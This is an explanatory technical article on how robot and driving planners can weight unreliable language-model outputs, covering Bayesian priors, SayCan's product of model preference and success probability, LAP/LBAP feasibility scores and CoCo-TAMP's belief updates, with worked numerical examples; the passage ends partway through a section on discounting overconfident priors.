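# How to weight unreliable language-model outputs in autonomous-system planning and decisions

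## What a planner can take from a language model, and how the answer can be wrong

Household robots and self-driving cars choose their actions with a planner, a program that compares the outcomes of different sequences of actions and picks one. The planner relies on information such as a map, a list of possible actions and a description of what each action does, but it usually lacks everyday knowledge, such as where people keep their toasters. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text and can, as a result, answer everyday questions. Many of their answers are right, but some are false and look just like the right ones, so whoever builds the system needs a rule for how much each answer may influence the planner's choice.

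### A robot looking for a jug, and a car behind a truck

Suppose someone asks a household robot for the water jug. The robot has a camera, an arm and a floor plan that doesn't show the jug. It can go to a place, open a door, pick something up and put it down. It could open every cupboard in turn, but *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes blind search of a whole home as too slow for real use. A language model can suggest likely locations for the robot to search first. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter and Mirsky, 2025) presents a benchmark for predicting where people most likely store a given item in a given household scene.

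Language models can also supply hidden preconditions, which are requirements people leave unwritten because they take them for granted, such as boiling water before making tea. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) deleted the action that starts a microwave, then gave a classical planner (one that works from a complete written list of actions and their requirements) the task of heating soup. The planner correctly returned "unsolvable", with no explanation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, received the same files and identified the missing action. In their other household task, the robot had to take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two classical planners produced seven-step plans that left the fridge door open, because the goal didn't penalise an open door. The language model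 added an eighth step to close it. Bachner and Gamliel ran few tests, so these examples show what a model can contribute but give little idea of how often it does.

Suppose a car is in the middle lane behind a slow truck, with a van behind it in the left lane. The car's sensors measure positions and speeds, but its planner needs relations, which are statements that link two things in a form the planner can use, such as "the truck is ahead of the car" and "the van is behind the car and closing". Given a description of the scene, a language model can output these relations and suggest a next action, such as staying behind the truck until the van has passed.

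### States, beliefs and search

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem in the usual way, as a set of states (complete descriptions of how the world could be), a set of actions, a rule for which state follows a given action in a given state, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal holds.

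Planners for physical machines usually add up costs, measured in seconds, energy or risk. When the result of an action is uncertain, the planner uses the expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. If an attempt to open a stiff drawer succeeds 80% of the time, taking 10 seconds when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, the expected cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 seconds.

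The jug raises a further difficulty, because part of the state is out of sight. The planner then keeps a belief, a probability for each state that might be the true one. The belief it holds before looking is its prior. After an observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state = (probability of the observation in that state × old belief in it) ÷ (the same product, summed over all states)

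Suppose a language model gives a 50% probability that a jug is on the table, 30% that it is in the cupboard and 20% that it is in the fridge. The robot looks at the table and detects no jug. Its camera misses a jug in plain view one time in ten, so the planner multiplies the table's 0.5 by 0.1 to get 0.05, and leaves the cupboard at 0.3 and the fridge at 0.2. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.55, gives 9% for the table, 55% for the cupboard and 36% for the fridge, so the robot goes to the cupboard next.

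The same calculation shows how an overconfident answer can make the robot repeat a failed search. If the model had put 98% on the table and 1% on each of the other two places, the table would still have been at 83% after the first look found nothing, and the robot would have looked there again. If the camera's misses are independent, a second failed look would have lowered the table to about 33%, level with the other two. A place that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the camera detects, because the rule multiplies the starting probability.

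Beliefs can also cover what the robot perceives. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a book-sorting task in which a book near the robot's gripper can look in the camera image as if the gripper already held it. A system that converts the image into one definite fact may plan from the wrong starting state. The paper's planner keeps both possibilities and selects a plan that is feasible under either.

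Knowing what each action would do still leaves the problem of choosing a sequence. Five available actions at each of ten steps make 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million. Monte Carlo tree search handles this by sampling. Starting from the present state, the planner follows the branches of a tree of actions it has already tried, adds a new branch, simulates onward to see how things turn out, and records the result on every branch it passed through. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. To decide which action to simulate next, a common version called UCT gives each action a score:

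score = average result so far + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of simulations run from this state, n is the number that began with this action, and c is a constant the designer sets. The average favours actions that have done well, and the square-root term favours actions with few simulations. For the car behind the truck, suppose 100 simulations have gone as follows, with results between 0 and 1.

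| Action | Simulations | Average result | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Move left | 25 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Brake | 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The next simulation tries braking, the least explored option, if c is 0.5, and keeping the lane if c is 0.1. The same formula can include an extra bonus for the action a language model suggests, so that early simulations try that action more often. If the bonus shrinks as simulations accumulate, a bad suggestion wastes some computation before better actions outscore it. If the bonus does not shrink, or if there is time for only a few simulations, the suggestion may determine which action the planner chooses.

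### Four kinds of error

Software that runs a language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Huang and colleagues ran one set of 100 navigation problems three times with the model DeepSeek-Flash. In one arrangement, the model translated a fully described floor plan into a formal language and a conventional solver worked from the translation. This arrangement solved 69 problems in the first run, 75 in the second and 69 in the third. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer is a good way to reduce errors from random variation. If each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, and only one alternative competes with it, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. Designers can also use how often the repeated answers agree to estimate reliability, which is called an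 agreement score.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not correct an error it makes every time. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) wrote out the furniture positions of real rooms as text, then compared the probabilities two language models gave to each real room and to altered copies of it. For movable furniture, in most rooms, the models gave a higher probability to a copy with everything piled near the middle of the floor than to the real room. Asking them again would not correct that preference, and asking a different model may not either. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can adjust to imperfect models, Samani and Atkeson (2026) warn that models with common training data or context can make similar errors, so their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

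A language model's answer can also be true in general but wrong in the case at hand. *iCORPP* (Zhang, Khandelwal and Stone, 2024) defines commonsense knowledge as what is normally but not always true, such as that office doors are closed over weekends. A robot that acts on that rule alone can take the wrong corridor when a door is open on a Saturday. In one task from the benchmark in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with an outdated memory of the jug on the dining table when the jug is in the fridge. A language model that answered "on the table" from general knowledge would give the robot the same false starting point. Similarly, hazard lights usually mean that a vehicle is stationary, but the truck in front of the car could have them on and still pull away. A better model would only partly solve this problem,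 because the missing fact is specific to the situation and the system has to observe it.

Last, a sensible answer may not match any action defined for the machine. The action that Bachner and Gamliel deleted from the microwave task was named "start-microwave", and the model proposed "turn-on-microwave". A person would read these as the same action, but a robot controller that looks up commands by name would not find the model's version, so somebody has to connect it to a skill the robot has. Formal languages are stricter still. When Huang and colleagues had the model Qwen3.8-27B translate fully described navigation problems for a solver, 17 to 20 of every 100 failed, nearly all because the solver could not use the file or because the plan contained an action that the simulator could not parse. Errors of this sort do relatively little harm because the software detects them before anything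 moves, whereas the robot discovers a wrong location for the jug only after crossing the house.

### Confidence is not reliability

A system can attach a confidence to each output, such as the probability the model assigned to its words, a percentage the model wrote when asked, or an agreement score. Reliability is how often a source's contributions are correct in a stated kind of situation, measured against some reference. Calibration is how well confidence matches reliability. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are correct. The invented answers below come from a confident and poorly calibrated model.

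| Object | Model's answer | Confidence | Where it was | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Kitchen | 90% | Kitchen | Yes |
| Milk | Fridge | 90% | Fridge | Yes |
| Jug | Cupboard | 90% | Fridge | No |
| Pillow | Bedroom | 90% | Bedroom | Yes |
| Towels | Bathroom | 90% | Wardrobe | No |
| Umbrella | Hall | 70% | Hall | Yes |
| Scissors | Kitchen drawer | 70% | Desk | No |
| Books | Living room | 70% | Living room | Yes |
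| Medicine | Bathroom | 70% | Kitchen | No |
| Iron | Laundry room | 70% | Laundry room | Yes |

Average confidence is 80%, but reliability is 60%. Three of five answers are right at each confidence level, so in this sample higher confidence doesn't help identify correct answers. One way to grade confidence levels is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and these ten answers score 0.29. Attaching 50% to every answer would have scored 0.25, and attaching the actual rate of 60% would have scored 0.24. Ten answers are far too few to judge the model's confidence levels, because a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get six or fewer right about 11% of the time.

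What to measure depends on the model's job. For a model that writes plans, Samani and Atkeson propose measuring the share that are valid. For a model that judges plans, they propose measuring separately how often it accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. They also advise recording each answer before other software repairs it, because otherwise the figure measures the whole system rather than the model. An estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced it, so a rate measured in tidy test kitchens may not hold in a student flat.

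The weight is the number or rule that sets how strongly the model's contribution affects the planner's choice. It need not equal either the confidence or the reliability, because it also depends on how bad a mistake would be. An answer that is right 60% of the time is good enough for choosing which cupboard to open first, but far too unreliable to justify changing lanes, where a mistake can cause a crash.

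### Six ways to rely on a model more or less

A numerical weight is one of several possible controls. Samani and Atkeson distinguish six controls and state what else the system must contain for each.

| Control | What the system decides | What it needs besides the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the model or another source supplies the contribution | Another source |
| Influence | How much weight the contribution gets | Other information to combine with it |
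| Invocation | When to ask for a new contribution | A way to continue without asking |
| Oversight | Whether to check the contribution before use | A way to check it |
| Persistence | Whether a contribution already in use stays in use | A way to continue without it |
| Latitude | Which options the model may choose from | A way to enforce the limits independently |

The last column is important because a robot can rely less on the model only if it can rely more on something else. If the model's answer is its only clue to the jug's location, reducing that answer's influence just returns the robot to blind search. The car is better placed because it can check a reported relation against radar (oversight), restrict the model to actions that keep a safe gap (latitude), or do both.

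Samani and Atkeson point out that relying less on a model also makes changes in its quality harder to detect, because a system observes outcomes only for the contributions it uses or checks. The system will miss any improvement after it stops asking and any decline after it stops checking. They recommend continuing to test a sample of answers.

### How accurate the models are

Early tests were discouraging for planning because language models produced true statements about kitchens more easily than the particular statement a robot needed. *Exploring Large Language Models as a Source of Common-Sense Knowledge for Robots* (Ocker, Deigmöller and Eggert, 2023) compared models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 97 action patterns that 20 people had completed. These patterns covered details such as which tool cuts bread, what state the bread is in before and after, and where the knife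 is in relation to it. OpenAI's models did best at naming tools, and the models did worse at naming the states of objects. When the researchers instead asked for any 100 action patterns about kitchens, they judged all 100 valid.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 standard planning problems with every fact stated. The two best models solved 63.4% of them, and the share of planned actions that could run ranged from 13.9% to 73.4%. Those models date from June 2024 to February 2025 and are several generations old, so the figures are historical.

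Newer results depend heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on finding a coin in a nine-room building whose connections the model could not see. When the models wrote the plans themselves, they solved 99 or 100 of 100 problems. But each had between 9 and 12 attempts per problem, and the number that failed varied widely with how much the model assumed. Models told to act only on observed facts averaged between 0 and 0.09 failed attempts per problem, while those told to guess the missing connections and plan all the way to the coin averaged 2.6 to 3.1. A failed attempt in a text game is only a rejected line of input, but a robot's might end at a closed door or with a broken glass.

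The figures were much lower for household tasks in a three-dimensional simulator. Muriki and colleagues ran 1,350 episodes of jobs such as preparing a guest table or packing a parcel. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its balance of accuracy, cost and speed, in three planning systems. In ReAct, the model picks one skill at a time and receives an observation after each. In VLM-TAMP, the model proposes intermediate goals and a symbolic planner fills in the steps. In Tru-POMDP, the model proposes hypotheses about the user's goal and the hidden objects, and the planner maintains a probability distribution over them. ReAct met every task requirement in 45.3% of episodes, Tru-POMDP in 33% and VLM-TAMP in 32%. ReAct met 71.7% of the individual requirements.

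Each system started with a memory of the home that was accurate, incomplete or out of date. The scores below are the share of requirements met, reduced when the robot took more actions than a person had needed.

| Memory at the start | ReAct | Tru-POMDP | VLM-TAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| With gaps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Out of date | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

ReAct loses about a quarter of its score when its memory is stale, as one would expect. The other two unexpectedly did best with false memories. Muriki and colleagues suggest that a clash between memory and observation may prompt useful exploration, but add that their data do not establish this. The table is thin evidence that keeping an explicit belief is not worth the trouble, because the researchers built their own adaptation of Tru-POMDP. A belief can only help if it includes the true state, and 17.8%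 of the adaptation's episodes showed a failure that they labelled "no hypotheses".

Miura provides the most direct measurement of how well language models predict where objects are, using two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. He had them generate furnished rooms, used these to build a prior over a target object's position, and measured how much of a real room a robot would search before finding the object. Compared with random search, the models' priors saved the robot from searching 1.5% to 7.7% of the room's area. This was 10% to 32% of the saving from a prior built from real rooms, or 29% to 58% when Miura smoothed both priors. The models correctly identified which objects belong in which type of room, so he advises using them for that and taking positions within a room from real layouts where these exist.

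A model can also make errors when using information it is given. In part of the coin experiment, Huang and colleagues supplied true statistics about the building, such as that one room lay directly east of another 86% of the time. When the models wrote formal descriptions for a solver, these statistics reduced failures from wrong assumptions by 42% to 46%. But the models also wrote the likelier relationships into those descriptions almost as if they were facts, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes restated a likely connection after the robot had observed that it was absent. All the statistics in the experiment were accurate, so the damage that wrong ones would do is still unmeasured.

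## SayCan multiplies the model's preference by the robot's chance of success

One of the earliest rules for weighting a language model's suggestions came from researchers at Google, who wanted a kitchen robot to act on requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model might suggest fetching a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system in which the model chooses from a fixed list of skills. SayCan multiplies the model's preference for each skill by an estimate of the robot's chance of carrying it out. The system is now dated, and its language model, PaLM, is many generations old, but later systems still build on this rule. The rule is also simple enough to show clearly what multiplying the two values can and can't correct.

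### Where the two numbers come from

A skill in SayCan is a short learned behaviour with a text label, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". SayCan gives the language model the request and the steps chosen so far, then reads the probability the model assigns to each label as the next piece of text. The model only scores these labels, so it cannot output an action name that the robot's controller doesn't recognise.

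The second number comes from a value function, a neural network that learns from many attempts at the skills. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the reward that the network predicts from the current camera image is an estimate of the chance of success. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty room. SayCan then computes, for every skill:

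score = probability of the label, given the request and earlier steps × probability of success, given the present state

The robot performs the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds that skill's label to the text and scores every option again, repeating this cycle until "done" scores highest.

Ahn and colleagues justify the product by assuming that a skill that succeeds advances the task with a probability equal to the language model's score for it, and that a skill that fails doesn't advance the task at all. Under these assumptions, the product is proportional to the probability that the skill advances the task.

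### A spilled drink, with invented numbers

Suppose someone has spilled a drink on a table covered with papers, and the only sponge is in another part of the kitchen. The robot can choose from four skills.

| Skill | Model's preference | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
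| Throw away the papers | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, which is a sensible step but impossible from where the robot stands. Multiplying each score by the robot's chance of success puts "find a sponge" first instead.

Suppose the model misreads the request as a wish to clear the table and gives "throw away the papers" 0.60 instead of 0.05. The product for that skill becomes 0.54, twice that of finding a sponge, so the robot throws the papers away. (The four preferences now add up to more than 1, but dividing them all by their sum would not change the order.) The robot would leave the papers alone only if its estimated chance of successfully throwing them away were below 0.45. That estimate contains no information about whether anyone wants the papers thrown away.

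Ahn and colleagues report a weakness of this kind in SayCan, which handled negation poorly, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". If the model favors picking up an apple because the request mentions one, and an apple is within reach, the success estimate supports the mistake. They improved the results by having the model write a short explanation of the request before it scored the skills, and they show a few successful examples. The explanation helped by changing the model's preference, since the robot's ability to pick up an apple wasn't the problem.

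### What the rule takes for granted

SayCan's product weights both factors equally, so a skill with a preference of 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of success scores the same as one with those numbers reversed. SayCan has no setting that reduces the model's influence on requests it often misunderstands. The factor that varies more has the greater effect on the ranking. If the success estimates for the feasible skills all lie between 0.5 and 0.95, they can change a score by a factor of two at most, while the model's preferences can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. In that case, the success estimates rule out impossible skills, and the model's preferences mostly determine the choice among the rest.

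The preference is also the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that an action helps. A language model computes the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a four-word label scores 0.41 and a six-word label 0.26, although both might describe the same action. Unless the designer corrects for this, long or unusually worded labels are at a disadvantage.

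The estimated chance of success also has limits. The robot learned some skills by imitating human demonstrations and others by trial and error, but the value functions that estimate success were all trained by trial and error. For an imitated skill, the estimate therefore describes a different controller from the one that moves the arm. The rule also ignores the harm a failure can do, so dropping a glass counts as zero progress, the same as dropping a sponge.

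Finally, SayCan keeps no record of the model's mistakes. After each step, it adds the chosen label to the text whether or not the skill worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the only feedback from the environment is the value function's assessment of the current scene, which may not reveal that an earlier step failed. They point to a follow-up system, Inner Monologue, that adds reports from success detectors or people to the text. SayCan also carries nothing over between requests, so a model that misread one request has the same influence on the next.

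### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested a one-armed wheeled robot on 101 requests involving 15 objects and five locations, first in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether each sequence of skills was a correct plan for the request, and three watched the robot and judged whether it achieved the task. Two votes out of three counted as a success.

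| Kind of request | Number | Mock kitchen: planned | Mock kitchen: executed | Real kitchen: planned | Real kitchen: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Plain, structured wording | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Varied starting states | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
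| Crowd-sourced wording | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Moving to the real kitchen barely affected planning, but the rate of successful execution fell by 14 percentage points. The drop was largest for plainly worded requests, where the planning rate stayed at 93% but the execution rate fell from 87% to 47%. With 15 requests in a group, a single request changes the group's rate by about seven points, so small differences between groups mean little.

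Part of the gap between planning and execution arises because the chance of failure compounds across skills. If every skill works 90% of the time, a plan of five skills works only 59% of the time, and SayCan evaluates one skill at a time. The gap was wider in an additional test with drawers. The system planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 33% of them because the drawer skills kept failing when it chained them together.

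To test what the multiplication contributed, Ahn and colleagues removed the success estimate and chose skills by the model's preference alone. The share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The loss was greatest for requests with varied starting states, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot may already be holding it. Correct plans for these requests fell from seven of 11 to two. Removing the estimate made no difference for plainly worded requests. Another version, in which the model wrote its plan freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill, reached 74%, 10 points below SayCan.

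Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the remaining errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long requests, the model often chose "done" too early, such as after bringing one of two objects. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, an older and smaller model, lowered the share of correct plans to 70% and of successful executions to 61%.

### LBAP and the correction of confidence

SayCan needs a trained success estimate for every skill, which is hard to provide for everything a robot might do in a home. It also picks the highest-scoring skill even when the second-highest scores almost the same. Mullen and Manocha (2024) addressed both problems in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* and later developed the method into LBAP.

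In the 2024 method, the language model first writes several possible next actions. It then sees them as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is used as its preference for that action. Because each option is scored as a single letter, longer descriptions are not penalized. The system multiplies each preference by a feasibility score and keeps the options above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person, as in the earlier system KnowNo.

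Mullen and Manocha tried three feasibility scores. The simplest is 1 if the robot has detected every object in the proposed action and 0 otherwise. It rules out "pick up the coffee cup" when the user mentioned a cup but there is none on the counter. The second is the average of a vision model's probabilities that the objects are present. The third is the probability that the language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene.

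The safety question partly closes the gap in SayCan, because it can lower the score of an action that is easy but dangerous, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. However, it uses a language model to check a language model, so the two answers may share an error. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks, because the prompt includes the metal bowl in the microwave as a worked example with the answer "False", and the test requests include placing a bowl in the microwave.

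Mullen and Manocha compared their method with KnowNo, which uses the same multiple-choice preferences but no feasibility score. They used GPT-4 for both and measured how often each system asked for help at a given success rate.

| Test | Success rate | KnowNo asks for help | With feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and bowls | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% |
| Kitchen requests, physical robot | 70% | 63% | 42% |

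The simulated result used only the check against the list of objects, which did better in simulation than either of the other scores. The kitchen result used that check multiplied by the safety answer. The physical robot had no arm, so it drove to the chosen object and a person put it in the robot's basket. The test therefore measured the choice of action and some navigation, but not grasping, which SayCan's robot often failed at. The robot also received a correct list of objects in nearly all tests. In 20 extra scenarios a vision model produced the list, and in four of them it listed objects that weren't there. The graded score helped remove these.

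Mullen and Manocha's revised method, *LBAP* (2025), uses Bayesian inference to correct the model's confidence based on scene grounding (whether the action fits what the robot perceives) and world knowledge. *LaMPP* (2023) had earlier treated a language model's expectations as a prior for interpreting images. For example, once a system has recognised a bathtub, it can infer that a nearby curtain is probably a shower curtain.

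An invented example shows the kind of correction Bayes' rule makes. Someone asks for a coffee cup, and the camera detects a mug and a sponge but no cup. The last column divides each product by the sum of the three products.

| Option | Model's confidence | Probability of this camera result if the option is right | Product | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 8% |
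| Pick up the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 23% |

The products alone give the same ranking. The division matters when the system compares a score with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the mug would fail on its product of 0.27 but pass after the division raises its score to 69%. The corrected figure still depends on accurate inputs. If the camera had reported a cup that wasn't there, the same calculation would have strengthened the wrong answer.

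Mullen and Manocha report that LBAP reduces requests for help by over 33% at a success rate of 70% in real-world tests. The 2024 method, which used plain multiplication, also reduced them by a third, from 63% to 42%, so this figure is not evidence that Bayesian inference works better.

### Combined scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the two ingredients but changes what they depend on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scores a skill by its usefulness times its chance of success, as SayCan does, but makes both terms depend on the earlier steps of a plan:

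skill score = P(skill is useful, given the request, the starting state and the earlier skills and their results) × P(skill succeeds, given the same information and the choice of this skill)

One of its example plans has the robot pick up a hook, pull a red box with it, put the hook down and then pick up the box. If the box starts out of reach, a rule based only on the present state gives "pick up the red box" a low score and cannot account for the hook making it possible. Scoring the whole sequence can, provided the system correctly predicts what each step will change. In practice, the method approximates usefulness by giving the language model the request, the earlier skills and the states they lead to, but not the explicit condition that those skills succeeded.

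*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) cites SayCan as background and adds a world model, which predicts what would follow from a candidate action. It divides each decision into five stages with defined inputs and outputs, so that the stages that propose actions, predict their results and select one can exchange information. The selection stage could then reject an action because the world model predicts that the papers would end up in the bin, an outcome that a chance of success alone does not describe.

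CURE, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, breaks the model's uncertainty into parts before combining them. It separates uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the task, then divides the first kind into how clear the task is and how familiar it is. To estimate familiarity, it can use random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on inputs like those in training and poor on others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar task. A single preference score mixes these causes together, even though a clearer instruction would help with an unclear task but not an unfamiliar one.

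*A Pragmatist Robot* (2025) addresses SayCan's lack of memory. A vision-language model picks each skill using the instruction, the current camera image and additional context. The paper aims to improve those choices through real-world experience, without extensive training or close human supervision. Experience can expose a wrong preference that a feasibility check would pass, but only if the robot finds out that the result was wrong. If it wrongly throws the papers away and records the throw as a success, it learns only that it can throw papers away.

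## CoCo-TAMP treats the model's answer as a starting belief

In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) present CoCo-TAMP. TAMP stands for task and motion planning, in which one system chooses both the actions and the physical movements that carry them out. The robot starts with a map of the rooms and the surfaces in them, but not the location of the object it needs to find. Before the search begins, CoCo-TAMP queries a language model for the object's likely location. It uses the answer as a prior and updates it with the camera's results. SayCan, by contrast, scores every skill with the language model at every step, so the model has as much influence at the tenth step as at the first.

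### From a multiple-choice question to a prior

To find a toaster, the software asks the model for the likeliest room on a lettered list and, as in Mullen and Manocha's method, reads how the model scores each letter. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a room = exp(score of its letter) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all the letters)

In a made-up example, scores of 6.0 for the kitchen, 3.5 for the garage, 3.2 for the living room and 2.5 for the bathroom become probabilities of 85%, 7%, 5% and 3%. Because the function is exponential, raising the kitchen's score to 8.9 would raise its probability to 99%. A similar question about surfaces gives a probability for each surface within a room. If the counter gets 60% within the kitchen, the prior for the kitchen counter is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%.

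These probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and small formatting details can change them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied only whether the software treated the space before the answer letter as part of the letter. That choice changed accuracy by up to 11%. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7. The version tuned to follow instructions had a gap of about 20 points either way. The test did not include GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that CoCo-TAMP used, so GPT-4o's calibration on questions like these needs to be measured separately.

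The order of the options also affects the model's answer. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models of the time tended to choose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku preferred the last. Kim and colleagues' sample question about a toaster lists the kitchen first. A designer can reduce this bias by asking the question with the rooms in several orders and averaging the results.

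### What one failed look does to the prior

The robot now goes to the kitchen and looks. A camera rarely covers a whole room, so CoCo-TAMP scatters sample points over the surfaces and counts how many are in view. The share in view is the visibility. The system also assumes that the detector misses a visible object 1% of the time and reports an absent one 1% of the time. If the robot detects no toaster, the two probabilities that Bayes' rule needs are:

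P(no detection, if the toaster is in the kitchen) = (1 − visibility) + visibility × error rate

P(no detection, if it is elsewhere) = 1 − visibility × error rate

With a visibility of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.01, these come to 0.109 and 0.991. The update for the four rooms is then:

| Room | Prior | Probability of no detection in the kitchen | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.093 | 38% |
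| Garage | 0.07 | 0.991 | 0.069 | 29% |
| Living room | 0.05 | 0.991 | 0.050 | 21% |
| Bathroom | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.030 | 12% |

If the model had given the kitchen 99%, the same failed look would have lowered it to 92%, a second to 54%, and a third to 12%, because each failed look divides the odds in favour of the kitchen by about nine. This calculation assumes that each look is an independent chance to see the toaster. If a cereal box hides the same corner of the counter every time, repeating the calculation lowers the kitchen's probability too fast.

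CoCo-TAMP partly addresses the problem of hidden corners by tracking a set of possible positions for the object, as well as its room and surface. When the robot looks and doesn't find the object, CoCo-TAMP rules out the positions in view but keeps the ones behind obstacles, so the robot has a reason to return to the same table and look from another side.

A very low prior can leave a room's probability uncertain even after a successful detection. A detection multiplies the odds for that room by 99, which raises a prior of 1% only to 50%. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero after any number of detections. Softmax never outputs zero, but a prior can still be zero if the software rounds small numbers down or the designer leaves a room off the list of options.

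### Belief as the price of a look

The belief reaches the planner through the cost of looking:

cost of a look = 1 ÷ belief that the object is there

The formula makes sense because the robot would need 1/p looks on average if every look had the same independent chance p of finding the object. Ignoring surfaces, the toaster example starts with a cost of 1.2 for the kitchen and 14.3 for the garage. After the failed look, the costs are 2.6 and 3.5, close enough that other costs in the plan could determine which room the robot chooses. With a 99% prior on the kitchen, its cost would still be only 1.1 after the failed look, and any other room's would be at least 11.9.

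### Evidence from other objects

The robot will see many things it isn't looking for, and some of them carry information. If it finds a banana on a table, an apple may well be nearby. CoCo-TAMP uses a language model for this as well. The model writes three sentences about the common uses of each object, and a second model turns the sentences into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings, s, runs from −1 to 1. When s is zero or more and there are R rooms, the system assumes:

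P(both objects are in the same room) = s + (1 − s) ÷ R

P(the other object is in a particular different room) = (1 − s) ÷ R

When s is negative, the formula makes two objects less likely than chance to share a room. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to the apple being in the kitchen and 10% to each of the other three rooms, and the similarity between apple and banana is 0.6. The probability that the banana is in the same room as the apple is then 0.7, and the probability that it is in any particular other room is 0.1. If the robot sees the banana in the living room, and the detector makes no mistakes, the apple's probability becomes 44% for both the kitchen and the living room, and 6% for each of the other two rooms.

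People often keep objects with similar uses in different rooms, such as a desk lamp and a bedside lamp. Even weak similarity affects the robot's belief. With four rooms, a similarity of 0.2 doubles the odds that two objects share a room. If the descriptions of a screwdriver and an apple score slightly above zero only because both describe household items in plain English, seeing the screwdriver will lead the robot to look for the apple in the wrong place.

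The formula also treats sightings as independent evidence given the apple's location. Three pieces of fruit in one bowl, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the apple, would multiply the odds for that room by 7 × 7 × 7, or 343. But the pieces are together because somebody put a fruit bowl there, so the system counts largely the same evidence three times.

Some objects, such as light switches, are spread around the home, so finding one in a bedroom is little help in locating the others. Before using a sighting, CoCo-TAMP asks the language model whether people tend to have that kind of object throughout a home. If the answer is "True", CoCo-TAMP ignores the similarity. The answer is another weight that the model sets, with only two possible values, and the system doesn't check it.

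### Two ways to discount a doubtful prior

Kim and colleagues use the softmax probabilities at full strength. A designer who suspects that they are too confident could discount them before the search, and there are two simple formulas for this. One raises every probability to a power a between 0 and 1 and rescales the results:

discounted probability = (original probability)ᵃ ÷ (sum of all the probabilities raised to the power a)

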